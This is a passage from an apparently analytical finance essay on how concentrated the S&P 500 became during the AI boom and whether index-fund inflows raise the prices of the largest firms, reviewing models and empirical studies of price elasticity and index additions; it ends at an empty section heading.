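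Capital Group's *AI boom brings opportunity and unease* shows that expected earnings at seven of the largest AI-exposed companies rose along with their market value up to June 2026. In the late 1990s, by contrast, prices ran far ahead of earnings.

More recent figures show a smaller valuation gap, but they should be read with caution. Fortune put the top ten's share of index profits at 34% in May 2026. A J.P. Morgan chart that Carlson reproduced in September shows the top ten with almost 40% of both value and earnings, which would mean the premium had nearly vanished. J.P. Morgan's series uses the past twelve months' earnings, according to Advisorpedia's *Record Market Highs Are Masking Growing Concentration Risks in Portfolios*, while Frawley used expected earnings.

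One-time investment gains also raised S&P 500 earnings in 2026. *U.S. earnings are exceptional. Stocks are playing catch-up* (Gupta and Roberts, 2026) reported that earnings in the latest season grew by nearly 52%, but by only about 32% without such gains at two of the index's largest companies. The gains raise those companies' share of profits for a year without showing that their businesses earn more.

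The profits may also be less secure than they look, because much of the money comes from other AI companies' spending. When Microsoft buys chips from Nvidia, Nvidia records the sale at once, while Microsoft spreads the cost over several years. Total reported profits therefore rise as long as the spending keeps growing. Cambridge Associates' *Has Artificial Intelligence Made Market Concentration Less Risky?* argues that much of the market's earnings growth now depends on capital spending by five companies. If those five cut back, the top ten companies' share of earnings could fall along with their valuations.

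### Earlier peaks

The US market has been almost this concentrated before. Using a century of data on the whole US market, Morningstar found that the ten largest stocks made up 37.7% of its value in October 2025, just above the previous month-end record of 37.3% in May 1932. From the 1920s to the late 1960s, the top ten regularly made up more than a quarter of the market.

For the S&P 500, Edwards and Didio's figures give the following record. Returns exclude dividends.

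| June of | Top-ten share | Index return per year over the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 38.2% | 1.2% |
| 1975 | 29.1% | 10.8% |
| 1985 | 19.5% | 12.5% |
| 1995 | 17.7% | 10.0% |
| 2005 | 20.9% | 5.5% |
| 2015 | 17.8% | 11.7% |
| 2025 | 38.2% | |

In 1965 AT&T made up 9.1% of the index, more than Nvidia did in January 2026, and General Motors made up 7.1%. The effective number of firms was below 50, about the same as in April 2026 after correcting for Alphabet. But the largest firms of 1965 had much less in common than those of 2026. They sold telephone service, cars, oil, computers, chemicals and film, so a bad year for one industry would not necessarily have hurt the others.

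Three of the ten largest companies in the index in 1965 later entered bankruptcy proceedings, and by 2025 the ten and their successor companies had shrunk to 2.4% of the index. The index had a poor decade and then recovered, averaging 7.4% a year over the full 60 years. The ten largest companies of 2025 all joined the index after 1965, with starting weights that add up to about 6%, and Edwards and Didio attribute roughly a third of the index's growth to them. Cap-weighted funds owned these future leaders while they were small, which is the main argument for holding the whole index through a change of leadership. Although S&P Dow Jones Indices earns fees from such funds, the arithmetic is sound.

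The market was less concentrated by this measure during the technology boom of the late 1990s. The top-ten share peaked at about 27% in 2000, according to Frawley. The cap-weighted index beat the equal-weight one by 31% over the three years to early 2000, then trailed it by 33% over the three years to 2003. A high top-ten share can also follow a collapse in prices, as the 1932 record did three years after the 1929 crash.

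A Bank of America chart, reproduced in Goelzer's *Weekly Market Update* (2026), compares how much of the US stock market earlier investment themes made up at their peaks. Railways reached about 63% in the late 1800s, the "Nifty Fifty" group of popular growth stocks about 40% in the early 1970s, and technology, media and telecoms about 41% in the late 1990s. Bianco added the 41-company AI list to this chart and found that its 49% exceeded every earlier peak except that of the railways. The ranking depends on which firms count as AI-linked. The Magnificent Seven's 34% is below all the earlier peaks, while BestBrokers' 62% almost matches that of the railways, although the railways were a whole industry rather than a handful of firms.

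Nobody can forecast much from so few episodes. Carlson cites research by Michael Mauboussin and Dan Callahan showing that S&P 500 returns were above average when concentration was rising and below average when it was falling. This is partly arithmetic, since a surge in the largest companies raises both the index and their share of it. The pattern does not help an investor who cannot tell when concentration will stop rising. Concentration passed its dot-com level in late 2020, and Morningstar notes that anyone who sold then would have missed several years of exceptional gains.

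### Other countries

Many foreign markets are more concentrated than the American one. Carlson reports that only Japan and India are less concentrated among the countries on another of Cembalest's charts. In South Korea, the ten largest companies make up around 80% of the market, and two of them make up almost half.

Part of the reason is that smaller markets have fewer large companies. The main German and French indices contain only 40 companies each, so ten of them would make up 25% of the index even if all were the same size, compared with 2% in an index of 500. The Stoxx 600, which covers 600 companies across Europe, is a fairer comparison, and its top ten make up only 15%, according to AJ Bell's *The FTSE, DAX and CAC are more concentrated than the S&P 500*. The S&P 500 is therefore unusually concentrated for an index with so many companies.

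### Concentration and the growth of indexing

Index funds and the top-ten share have both grown since 2015, but this does not show that one caused the other. Frawley argues that passive inflows reinforce the rise, offering as evidence only that ten companies receive more than $40 of every $100 invested. That figure merely reflects the companies' size.

Market concentration has not always followed the growth of index funds. The top-ten share reached 37% in 1932 and 38% in 1965, before fund companies sold index funds. It fell by about three points between 2005 and 2015, while indexing was growing quickly. Index funds may still have contributed to the latest rise.

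Buying a company's existing shares does not in itself add to its profits, so any direct effect of index money should appear mainly in the nine points that came from higher valuations. But investors may also have paid more for the largest companies because they hoped profits there would keep growing faster than at other companies, so the nine points are not an estimate of that effect.

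## Why index money could raise the prices of the largest firms

An index fund's purchases raise a firm's share price more when the investors who sell to the fund require a larger price increase before they will sell.

### When switching to index funds changes no prices

Jiang and colleagues prove that if all investors, active and passive, hold every stock in proportion to its market value, savers can move any amount from active funds to index funds without changing any prices, because the index funds buy exactly the shares that the active funds sell.

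The result holds only if the index covers every share in the market and no group of investors favours particular firms out of sentiment. Active investors must also be free to take the other side of any trade, including by betting against a firm. Finally, the money going into index funds must come out of active share funds, so that the total invested in shares stays the same.

Real markets meet none of these conditions. When savers buy index funds with wages or with money taken out of bonds, they add to the total demand for shares. The S&P 500 covered only 81.5% of the value of listed US firms in April 2024, so a saver who moves from an active fund that holds the whole market to an S&P 500 fund sells small firms and buys large ones. When enthusiasts bid up a popular firm, active investors tend to hold less of it than the index does, so a saver who switches from an active fund to an index fund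 ends up with more of it. How far prices then move depends on how freely the remaining active investors can respond.

### Price elasticity and the inelastic markets hypothesis

The price elasticity of demand measures how much the number of shares investors want changes when the price changes. If a price rises by 10% and investors cut the number of shares they want by 2%, the elasticity is 0.2. At that elasticity, a buyer who wants 1% of the shares must push the price up by 5% before other investors will sell them. The ratio of the price change to the purchase is called the multiplier, and it equals one divided by the elasticity.

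Standard finance models imply an elasticity of 10 to 20 for the stock market as a whole, so buying 1% of the market should raise its price by at most 0.1%. Gabaix and Koijen's *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (2021) estimates that the elasticity is about 0.2. Moving $1 from bonds into shares would then raise the market's total value by about $5, with estimates ranging from $3 to $8. Gabaix and Koijen call this the inelastic markets hypothesis. Before publishing it, they asked nearly 300 people, through Twitter and an online finance seminar, how much moving $1 billion from bonds into shares would add to the market's value, and the median answer in both groups was zero.

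Their reasoning starts from funds with fixed mandates. In a simple example, one fund owns the entire stock market, 80 shares at $1 each, along with $20 of bonds, and must keep 80% of its money in shares. A saver moves $1 from a bond fund into this mixed fund. The fund now has $21 of bonds, so it needs $84 of shares. It already owns all 80 shares, so it can meet its mandate only if the price rises to $1.05. The saver's dollar included 80 cents meant for shares, and the market's value rose by $4, five times as much.

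For a fund that responds somewhat to expected returns, the elasticity is:

elasticity = 1 − share of the fund in equities + (responsiveness × dividend yield)

Responsiveness measures how strongly the fund shifts towards shares when their expected return improves. Gabaix and Koijen use an equity share of 87.5%, a responsiveness of 1 and a dividend yield of 3.7%, which gives an elasticity of 0.16. Allowing for inflows fading over time raises it to 0.2. To estimate the elasticity from data, they looked for large institutions' or sectors' trades that common influences could not explain, and measured how prices responded.

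They also looked for investors who might steady the market and found few. Hedge funds held less than 5% of US shares and sold during the 2008 crisis. *Limited Risk Transfer Between Investors* (Gabaix, Koijen and colleagues, 2025) finds that investors pass about 0.65% of risk to one another per quarter, less than a tenth of what leading models predict. If investors responded strongly to prices, even modest disagreements should produce heavy trading. *A Bound on Price Impact and Disagreement* (Van der Beck, Bretscher and Fu, 2025) argues more generally that when prices swing widely and holdings barely change, either almost all investors agree or their trades have large effects on prices.

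The $5 estimate applies to money that moves from bonds to shares, so it doesn't cover a switch between two share funds. It is also an estimate for the market as a whole, and index money benefits the largest firms most only if their prices respond more than other firms' prices do.

### Objections to the $5 estimate

*This piece is proving to have legs* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, raises the concern that the hypothesis implies excess returns. If uninformed buying pushes prices far from their proper level, patient investors should be able to profit. Gabaix and Koijen answer that the profits are too small to detect. With a dividend yield of 3%, a permanent inflow that raises prices by 10% lowers the expected return by only 0.3 percentage points a year. Even doubling prices would lower it by about two points, which is within the margin of error of 30 years of data.

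Vayanos's *Discussion of In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (2020) compared the estimated multiplier of 5 with the effect of central banks' bond purchases. Studies of the US programme suggested that buying about 4.4% of government bonds raised ten-year bond prices by around 1.5%, a multiplier of 0.33. Adjusting for the longer life of shares raises this to about 1, and their greater risk should raise it further. Vayanos found the estimate of 5 surprisingly large but not out of line with other markets, and asked for specific episodes that would make it more tangible.

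A more fundamental objection is that the studies may understate how strongly investors respond to prices. In *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets*, Van Binsbergen, David and Opp (2026) imagine that the Federal Reserve credibly promises to keep an asset's price 1% above its normal level for a year. Investors have no reason to sell at once, because they can sell later at the same higher price. A researcher who watched their holdings would conclude that demand doesn't respond to price. Yet they would sell heavily in the week the support ended. If investors can trade daily and a price change lasts two years on average, the usual methods would find only 1/730 of the true elasticity.

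Chaudhry (2026), in a conference discussion with the same title, accepted much of this but disputed its relevance. Customers stock up on cereal when a shop cuts the price for one day, but see no need to hurry when the cut is permanent. Both responses are real, but the second is the one that matters for lasting changes in demand. *Demand Elasticity in Dynamic Asset Pricing* raises the related problem that large trades alter a stock's risk as well as its expected return. In its calibrated model, the measured response of demand is only about 40% of the response with risk held fixed.

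Chaudhry's point applies to retirement savings because they often stay in index funds for decades. The two sides also disagree less about price effects than about elasticities. Van Binsbergen and colleagues calculate that a permanent purchase could plausibly have a multiplier of around 2 or higher even if investors face no restrictions. A reasonable reading of this work is that lasting inflows have a multiplier between 1 and 5. Even the low end of that range is far above what standard models imply.

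### Why a very large firm's own risk matters

Jiang and colleagues explain why the largest firms' prices might respond most to index money. Their model has three kinds of investor. Experts, who represent active investors, can buy or short any stock. Non-experts can hold only an index fund and a riskless asset. Noise traders want a fixed number of shares in each firm whatever the price. *Noise Traders* (Dow and Gorton, 2006) describes such traders as a theoretical device for solving certain basic problems in finance, but a famous company's loyal retail investors are a close real-world example.

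Each firm's dividends depend partly on the whole economy and partly on its own fortunes. The firm-specific part creates idiosyncratic risk, which usually matters little because investors can spread it across many firms. Suppose a firm's own news moves its price by 30% in a typical year. If the firm makes up 0.02% of a portfolio, the portfolio moves by 0.006%. If it makes up 8%, roughly Nvidia's weight in the S&P 500 in January 2026, the portfolio moves by 2.4%. Investors therefore demand extra return for holding a giant firm's idiosyncratic risk, but almost none for a small firm's.

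When new savings enter an index fund, the fund buys shares from active investors. Those investors then bear less risk, so they accept a lower return and prices rise. A small firm's price rises only through its beta, which is how strongly its price moves with the market. A giant firm's price also rises because active investors bear less of the risk specific to that firm. This second effect doesn't require noise traders or an incomplete index.

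### How a higher price can feed on itself

The effect is stronger when active investors are betting against a firm. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less, and loses money if the price rises. Suppose noise traders want so many shares of a giant firm that active investors, on balance, have a short position in it. When some savers move from active funds to index funds, they go from that short position to holding the firm at its index weight, so the switch adds demand.

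The remaining active investors can supply these shares only by shorting more. They require a higher price to do so because the firm is too big for them to diversify away its own risk. But a higher price also makes the stock's swings larger in dollars. A 10% move is $10 on a $100 share and $15 on a $150 share. These larger swings make the short positions riskier, so the investors want to reduce them, which pushes the price up again.

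This feedback comes from active investors, since index funds don't trade when a price rises. It works only if the active investors are short the firm's stock. Jiang and colleagues explained in conference slides that if active investors own the stock, larger price swings make them more willing to sell, which dampens the rise.

### The pricing formula with numbers

For the part of a firm's dividends that depends on its own fortunes, the model's pricing equation simplifies when those dividends are at their long-run average:

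value = yearly dividend ÷ discount rate

discount rate = (r ÷ 2) × (1 + √(1 + k × h))

Here r is the riskless interest rate, which Jiang and colleagues set at 3%. The holding h is how much of the firm each active investor owns, divided by how much they would own if everyone held the market portfolio. It is 1 at market weight, 0 if they own none, and negative if they are short. The number k rises with the firm's size, the volatility of its dividends and investors' dislike of risk. In the calibration, k is about 1.74 for the largest firms and 0.003 for the smallest.

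| Active investors' holding (h) | Largest firms: discount rate | Largest firms: value of $1 a year | Smallest firms: value of $1 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.98% | $25.10 | $33.31 |
| 0.5 | 3.55% | $28.16 | $33.32 |
| 0 | 3.00% | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| −0.5 | 2.04% | $49.03 | $33.34 |

Each step down the table takes the same number of shares from active investors. The value of these dividends rises by 12%, then 18%, then 47% for the largest firms, but barely changes for the smallest. In the calibration, these dividends account for a little over a third of a giant firm's share price, so the whole price changes by much less than these percentages.

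### Results by firm size

The calibration is modelled on the US market and has 1,686 firms in five size groups. Passive investors start as 10% of all investors, and their number then rises sixfold. The added passive investors are new investors in the first version, while in the second they switch from active funds, leaving active investors at 40% of the total. The large-firm index in the table covers the top 186 firms, and the "popular" firms are those in which noise traders hold 30% of the shares.

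| Firms in group | Average value, April 2024 | New money, all-share index | Switch to large-firm index, no noise traders | Same switch with noise traders: popular firms | Same switch with noise traders: other firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $2,175bn | +7.5% | +5.3% | +9.6% | +2.0% |
| 30 | $379bn | +6.2% | +1.7% | +2.3% | +0.6% |
| 150 | $94bn | +6.0% | +0.1% | +0.2% | −0.2% |
| 750 | $16bn | +6.6% | −0.7% | −0.6% | −0.7% |
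| 750 | $2.9bn | +7.7% | −0.6% | −0.6% | −0.6% |

When new money enters an all-share index, the share prices of the smallest firms rise slightly more than those of the largest, because small firms have higher betas. The largest firms' prices still rise more than their own betas would predict. They clearly rise more than the smallest firms' prices only when the index leaves out small firms. New money entering the large-firm index raises the largest firms' prices by 9.0% and the smallest firms' prices by 7.5%.

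The choice of index can reverse the result. If savers switch from active funds to an index that leaves out the 36 largest firms, the prices of the largest firms fall by 6.6%. A switch to an index of large firms is more realistic for the US, where S&P 500 funds held between 47% and 87% of the money in US share index mutual funds in the years Jiang and colleagues studied.

Even then, the effect on concentration is small. The six largest firms made up about a quarter of the market in April 2024. If their prices rose 5.3% while the whole market rose 1.6%, their combined weight would increase by less than one percentage point. By comparison, higher valuations added about nine points to the top ten's share of the S&P 500 between 2015 and 2025. The calibration also assumes a larger shift to passive investing than the US has seen.

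However, the calibration may understate the effect. It implies an elasticity of 4.9 for the whole market, about 25 times Gabaix and Koijen's estimate. Jiang and colleagues suggest that real markets may have fewer truly active investors than their model, and that most estimates measure short-run responses while theirs is long-run. The price effects they estimate in statistical tests are much larger than those in the calibration.

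### How a switch can raise the whole market

A move from active to passive funds brings no new money into shares, but the gains for some firms can still exceed the losses for others. This is because, in the pricing formula, a firm's value rises more when active investors sell its shares than it falls when they buy the same number. For example, if active investors hold a giant firm at half its market weight, selling the rest of their holding raises the value of $1 a year of the firm's own dividends by $5.18, while buying the same number of shares lowers it by $3.05.

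With noise traders and an all-share index, this lopsidedness raises the market by 0.09%. Most of the effect comes from leaving small firms out of the index. Savers who switch to a large-firm index sell small firms and buy giants, and these trades move the giants' prices a lot but barely move the small firms' prices. The market then rises by 1.6% without noise traders and 1.7% with them. Popularity therefore affects which giant firms gain, but adds little to the rise in the market as a whole.

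### Doubts about the model's assumptions

In a 2022 conference discussion of the work by Jiang and colleagues, the economist Lorenzo Pandolfi said that its noise traders "are not very noisy". These traders hold a constant number of shares, much like passive investors who follow a slightly different index, whereas real enthusiasts change their minds and trade. If they take profits as the price rises, they supply some of the shares that index funds want and weaken the effect. If they buy more because the price is rising, they strengthen the effect and make shorting riskier.

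Pandolfi also questioned the assumption that a firm's dividends per share become more volatile as those dividends grow. If dividend swings instead stayed the same size in dollars, firm size would have no effect, and a switch from active to passive investing would leave the value of the index unchanged. The 2025 version of the paper includes data showing that volatility does rise with the level of dividends.

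The argument is weaker where it relies on short sellers. Most mutual funds cannot short, and hedge funds are small relative to the market. Active investors as a group own large amounts of the biggest US firms, though they tend to hold less than the index weight. Jiang and colleagues answer that the managers described earlier, who may have to buy more of a rising stock to stay close to an index, face a risk similar to that of short sellers. The feedback is therefore plausible without actual short positions, but its strength depends on how many managers face such limits and how strict the limits are.

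The model also fixes the number of shares. Real firms can issue more when their share price is high, and they often do when passive investors buy. Gabaix and Koijen show that any such response adds directly to the market's elasticity and so reduces the effect of an inflow on prices, though they judge the response to be small for the market as a whole.

### Who sets prices as indexing grows

If index funds ignore whether a share is cheap or expensive, other investors have to work it out. Grossman and Stiglitz's *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) argues that prices can never reflect all available information when it is costly to collect. If they did, investors couldn't earn back the cost of research and would stop doing it. The market settles at what Grossman and Stiglitz call an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices are wrong by just enough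 to pay for the research.

The profit from finding mispriced stocks limits the damage that indexing can do. Suppose research on a group of stocks costs a fund $10 million a year, and mistakes in their prices are worth a total of $200 million a year to the funds that find them. Twenty funds can cover their costs. If savers move to index funds and ten of the twenty close, the other ten can earn $20 million each, and probably more, because prices will contain more mistakes. The higher profits would give investors a reason to return to research.

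A few active traders may be enough to keep prices accurate because index funds don't trade on news. When a firm reports bad results, index funds don respond by buying the shares that informed investors are selling, so the price can fall quickly even if index funds own much of the firm. Little research is lost, too, if the savers who switch to index funds had been picking stocks badly or paying closet indexers. Jiang and colleagues cite a model by Bond and Garcia in which cheaper indexing draws uninformed traders away from single stocks and makes the prices of those stocks more informative. *Powering Past Peak Passive* (2024), a review of research on passive investing and market efficiency, describes theories in which passive investing can peak at a higher level than Grossman and Stiglitz's model would allow.

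Investors can know that a firm is overpriced and still not trade enough to correct its price. In Jiang and colleagues' model, all investors have the same information, yet index money still pushes up the prices of giant firms because active investors will take on only so much of one firm's risk. Suppose a $5 trillion firm is 10% too expensive. Chaudhry estimates that trading 1% of a company's shares typically moves its price by about 2%. At that rate, investors would have to sell roughly $250 billion of the firm's shares to correct the price, compared with $500 million for an equally overpriced $10 billion firm. If they shorted that much of the larger firm and its price rose another 20% before falling, they would be down about $50 billion at the peak.

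## What the evidence shows about index money and large-firm prices

Between 1996 and 2020, the largest US companies tended to outperform the rest of the S&P 500 in quarters when index funds took in more money than usual. This is the most direct evidence that index money raises the largest companies' prices more than others', but it doesn't fully separate cause from effect. If the same pattern held during the AI boom, flows into index funds would account for roughly a fifth of the rise in concentration from 2023 to 2025, though this estimate has a wide margin of error.

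### Fund flows and the largest firms' returns

Jiang and colleagues tested their model on 99 quarters, ending in December 2020. For each quarter, they calculated what fraction of the S&P 500's value belonged to the index funds that track it. The change in that fraction is their measure of passive flow:

passive flow = (fund assets ÷ index value) this quarter − (fund assets ÷ index value) last quarter

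A general rise in share prices does not affect this measure, because the funds still own the same fraction of the index. That fraction rises when savers add money. The flow averaged 0.05% of the index's value per quarter, with a standard deviation of 0.09%. Over the period, the fraction they owned rose by about five percentage points.

Jiang and colleagues then compared each quarter's flow with how far the largest firms beat the index in the same quarter. They ranked firms by size at the end of the previous quarter, so that a firm's rise during the quarter could not put it in the top group. They also controlled for the index's return and for the VIX, a measure of how volatile investors expect the market to be.

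| Largest firms in the S&P 500 | Extra return over the index per standard deviation of flow | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 0.69% | 2.5 |
| Top 50 | 0.53% | 3.7 |
| Top 100 | 0.30% | 3.0 |
| Top 150 | 0.21% | 2.3 |
| Top 200 | 0.15% | 1.6 |

The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its margin of uncertainty, and a value above about 2 means chance alone is unlikely to explain the estimate. The effect is larger for narrower groups of firms, as the model predicts. But flows and the other variables together account for only about 5% of the variation in the top ten's lead over the index.

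Jiang and colleagues also added up the effect over 99 quarters. With an average flow of 0.56 standard deviations, the top 50 firms would gain 0.528% × 0.56 × 99, or about 29%, relative to the index. The top 50 actually lagged the index by an average of 0.17% a quarter, or about 17% in all, so the estimate implies that they would have lagged by about 46% without index money. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the price effect may partly reverse later, in which case adding up the quarters overstates it. In their calibrated model, the corresponding effect is at most 4%.

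The coefficient for the top ten is also surprisingly large. Dividing 0.69% by 0.09% gives an extra return of about 7.6% for each 1% of the index that funds buy. That exceeds the multiplier of 1 to 5 that is reasonable for lasting inflows, even though it counts only the top ten's return above the index and excludes any rise in the index itself. S&P 500 fund flows may move with other money that follows similar weights, such as total-market funds and pension funds that index in-house, in which case the measured flow is only part of the total. Some of the flows may also be a response to the returns.

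### Do the flows cause the returns?

When the largest firms outperform the rest of the index, active managers who underweight them fall behind. Savers who notice may move to an S&P 500 fund. If they move within the same quarter, flows into index funds and large-firm returns will rise together even if the savers' purchases have no effect on prices. Controlling for the return of the whole index does not solve this problem, because these savers respond to the gap between the returns of the largest firms and those of other firms.

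Jiang and colleagues got around this problem by using the timing of retirement contributions. Many US workers put part of each pay cheque into index funds through a retirement plan, so more money arrives at the start of the month, regardless of how the largest firms have performed. Using nearly three million daily stock returns, they found that the ten largest stocks' daily returns, relative to other S&P 500 stocks, were about 0.03 percentage points higher in the first seven days of the month than in the rest of the month. The difference was about 0.02 points for the top 50 and close to zero for the top 200.

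Stock returns don't affect when people get paid, so this is better evidence of causation than the quarterly comparison. But workers' contributions go into active funds too, and economic news such as the monthly US jobs report often comes out in the same week. The test also uses only the date, not the amount of money, so it supports the direction of the effect but doesn't confirm its size.

In the model, a firm's own risk matters only if the firm is large relative to the whole economy, so flows into an index of small companies should not favour its largest members. Jiang and colleagues tested this by repeating the analysis for the S&P 600 over 77 quarters. They found no significant effect, with estimates of around −0.4% to −0.5% per standard deviation of flow. This counts against any explanation in which flows favour the top of every index. However, the estimates are imprecise, and one version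 is consistent with an effect as large as the one for the S&P 500's top 50. Savers are also more likely to chase famous giants than the leading firms in a small-company index, so reverse causation could produce the same contrast.

The model also predicts that flows make the largest firms' own price swings bigger. In the quarter after a flow one standard deviation above average, firm-specific volatility was 3.6% higher for the top 50 firms and 1.9% higher for other firms. For a top-50 stock, that would raise volatility of 20% to about 20.7%. Only the difference between the two increases is statistically significant. ThinkAdvisor reports a related concern that flows make the largest stocks move together more. The volatility test does not support this, because larger firm-specific swings would, all else equal, make these stocks move together less.

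Taken together, the tests make it likely that index flows favour the largest firms, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

### What happens when a stock joins the S&P 500

Additions to an index allow a cleaner test, because index funds must buy the stock regardless of its prospects. In 1986, Andrei Shleifer and, separately, Lawrence Harris and Eitan Gurel found that stocks joining the S&P 500 rose by about 3% around the announcement. Their work challenged the view that a stock's price doesn't change when investors buy it for reasons unrelated to news about the firm.

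Greenwood and Sammon tracked this index effect through 2020. They measured each stock's return minus the S&P 500's, from the day before the announcement to the day after the change took effect. The table separates firms that moved up from the S&P MidCap 400, an index of mid-sized companies, from direct additions, which had not been in any of S&P's smaller-company indices.

| Period | All additions | Direct additions | Moved up from MidCap | Deletions | Multiplier for additions |
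|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | +3.4% | | | −4.6% | |
| 1990s | +7.4% | +10.2%* | +6.7%* | −16.1% | 6.75* |
| 2000s | +5.2% | +8.8% | +2.7% | −12.4% | 3.6 |
| 2010–2020 | +1.0% | +5.4% | −1.8% | −0.6% | 0.37 |

*From 1995. Figures for the last period vary slightly between versions of the article.

The decline is puzzling because index funds were buying much more. Funds tracking the S&P 500 bought almost none of a new member's shares in the early 1990s, but an average of 7.5% of them in 2020. If prices had kept responding to this buying the same way, the jump should have grown.

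### Why the index effect shrank

Part of the answer is that sales by other index funds now offset many purchases. When a stock moves up from the MidCap index, S&P 500 funds buy it and MidCap funds sell it. By the last period, such moves made up 63% of additions, and index funds' net purchases averaged 0.3% of the firm's shares, compared with 5.6% for direct additions. The average across all additions was therefore a little over 2%. A price rise of 0.8% on purchases of that size gives a multiplier of less than 0.4.

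Changes in the kind of firm that joins the index explain little of the decline. New members became smaller relative to the index, but Greenwood and Sammon estimate that this accounts for only about half a percentage point of it.

Traders may also have learned to buy before the announcement, but Greenwood and Sammon conclude that this anticipation played a limited role. In the 100 trading days before the announcement, future members beat the index by 9.6% in the 1990s and by 18.7% in the 2010s. From the same starting point to ten days after the announcement, the total gain was 17.2% in the 1990s and 19.8% in the 2010s. These figures could mean that the jump now happens earlier, but S&P's committee also tends to choose stocks that have already risen. In the last 20 days before the announcement, when early buying is most likely, the gain rose only from 1.5% to 2.4%. Even with those 20 days included,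 the multiplier fell by a factor of about seven.

The remaining explanation is that the market handles index changes better. Banks have built specialist trading desks, and investors who expect index funds to buy prepare to sell to them. In 2020, total institutional ownership of a new index member rose by only 0.65% of its shares, even though index trackers bought 7.5%, so other institutions must have sold almost as much as the trackers bought. Active mutual funds hardly changed their holdings, so the sellers were probably hedge funds, pension funds and endowments. Companies rarely issued many new shares around these dates. Sammon and Shim found that companies are the largest providers of shares to passive investors, but that finding concerns purchases over longer periods.

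The index effect has not disappeared for every kind of addition. Direct additions still rose by 5.4% on average in the last period. Greenwood and Sammon attribute this to Tesla, which gained 53% between the announcement and its entry. But they count about 57 direct additions, so removing Tesla would lower the average only to about 4.5%. With index funds buying 5.6% of the shares, a 4.5% rise implies a multiplier of around 0.8. The decline is also less clear for stocks that entered the Russell 1000, another index of large US companies, from outside the Russell indices. They rose by 17.0% in the 2000s and 8.5% in the 2010s, but the difference is not statistically significant.

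Greenwood and Sammon estimate that the price jump is 18 percentage points larger for each additional 1% of the index's value that a new member represents. The average addition is only 0.09% of the index, so this estimate relies on a few unusually large firms, but it fits the idea that investors find it harder to absorb purchases of a giant firm.

The low multiplier for a typical addition is therefore weak evidence of how steady saving affects the largest companies. An index change happens once, on a known date, and usually involves a firm small enough for sellers to diversify away its risk. Monthly contributions to index funds continue for years, and much of the money goes to companies whose firm-specific risk is hard for investors to diversify away.

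### How far other investors compensate

When some investors stop responding to prices, others have more to gain by responding to them. In principle, these other investors could make up for the lost responsiveness completely. *How Competitive Is the Stock Market* (Haddad, Huebner and Loualiche, 2025) estimates that they make up for about two-thirds of it.

The estimate uses the holdings of large US institutions from 2001 to 2020. Each institution trades many stocks and faces a different mix of other investors in each one. Haddad and colleagues examined whether the same institution responds more strongly to price in stocks where the other investors respond weakly. A fad can affect both a stock's price and who owns it, so they predicted each stock's price and mix of investors from the range of stocks that each institution had held over the previous three years, a range that depends largely on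 the institution's mandate.

They found that when the elasticity of a stock's investors as a whole falls by 1, an individual active investor's elasticity rises by about 3. The effect of a small change in active investing is then:

part of the change that remains = 1 ÷ (1 + 3 × active share)

Active investors held an average of 68% of a typical stock over the period, so the part that remains is 1 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.68), or 33%. Their share fell from 81% to 59%, a decline of 32% on the logarithmic scale the calculation uses. A third of that is an 11% fall in the elasticity of demand for individual stocks.

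Here "passive" means any investor whose demand does not respond to price, including many institutions that are not index funds. The estimated response stayed between about 2.3 and 3.3 in more than a dozen variations of the method. But it fell almost to zero when Haddad and colleagues left out the correction for who owns each stock. The finding therefore depends on the assumption that the range of stocks an institution holds is unrelated to temporary changes in demand.

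A fall in elasticity makes each trade move prices more, but it does not raise prices by itself. At an elasticity of 0.4, roughly the average in the study, buying 1% of a firm's shares raises its price by 2.5%. If the elasticity then falls by 11%, the same purchase raises the price by 2.8%.

For the largest firms, differences in elasticity between stocks matter more than this change over time. Haddad and colleagues found that elasticity is lower for larger companies, partly because an institution trades its larger positions more cautiously than its smaller ones. The larger half of institutions' positions accounted for only 9% of their trading activity, measured by proportional changes in holdings. If a larger firm's elasticity is half that of a smaller firm, an index fund that buys the same fraction of both raises the larger firm's price by twice the percentage. The finding supports Jiang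 and colleagues' result using a different method and data, although Haddad and colleagues caution that their elasticity estimates for the very largest stocks are unrealistically low.

Greenwood and Sammon found that prices have become less sensitive to index changes, while Haddad and colleagues found that prices have become more sensitive to trading in general. Both findings can be true because specialist traders prepare for index changes in a way that nobody does for every shift in demand.

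### Accurate prices and high prices

Other research finds that indexing has done little harm to the accuracy of prices. In *On Index Investing*, Coles, Heath and Ringgenberg (2022) studied the effect of index ownership using the yearly reshuffle between the Russell 1000 and the Russell 2000, which covers the next 2,000 companies by size. A firm that moves from the bottom of the Russell 1000 to the top of the Russell 2000 gets a much higher index weight, and so more index-fund owners, even if its business has hardly changed.

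Coles and colleagues found that investors then did less research on the firm, as measured by Google searches, views of its regulatory filings and analysts' reports. Yet its price contained as much information as before. This is what Grossman and Stiglitz's theory predicts. A study can find no effect because its data are too noisy, but *On Index Investing* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022) explains that their tests had a high probability of detecting a change.

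In *Which Investors Matter for Equity Valuations and Expected Returns*, Koijen, Richmond and Yogo (2023) model different investors' demand for shares. They estimate that the move from active to passive management had a large effect on share prices but a small effect on how informative those prices were. The effect on informativeness was small, they explain, because on average money did not move from better-informed investors to less-informed ones.

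These results are compatible because accuracy, as researchers usually measure it, doesn't depend on the overall level of prices. They measure how well differences in price predict differences in later profits, or how quickly prices respond to news. Suppose investors expect one giant firm to earn $100 billion a year and another to earn $80 billion, and they value both at 25 times earnings. The firms are worth $2,500 billion and $2,000 billion. If index money raises both prices by 10%, they are worth $2,750 billion and $2,200 billion. The more profitable firm is still worth 25% more, and news that cuts either firm's expected profits by a fifth still cuts its price by a fifth. These measures of accuracy would therefore not detect the 10% increase.

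Coles and colleagues' evidence therefore counts against the concern that nobody will study companies any more, but not against the concern that index money makes giants expensive. It also comes from firms ranked around 1,000th by size, near the boundary between the two Russell indices. If flows raise giants' prices relative to those of smaller firms with the same prospects, comparisons between firms of very different sizes could become less accurate without this test detecting it.

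### Evidence from the AI boom

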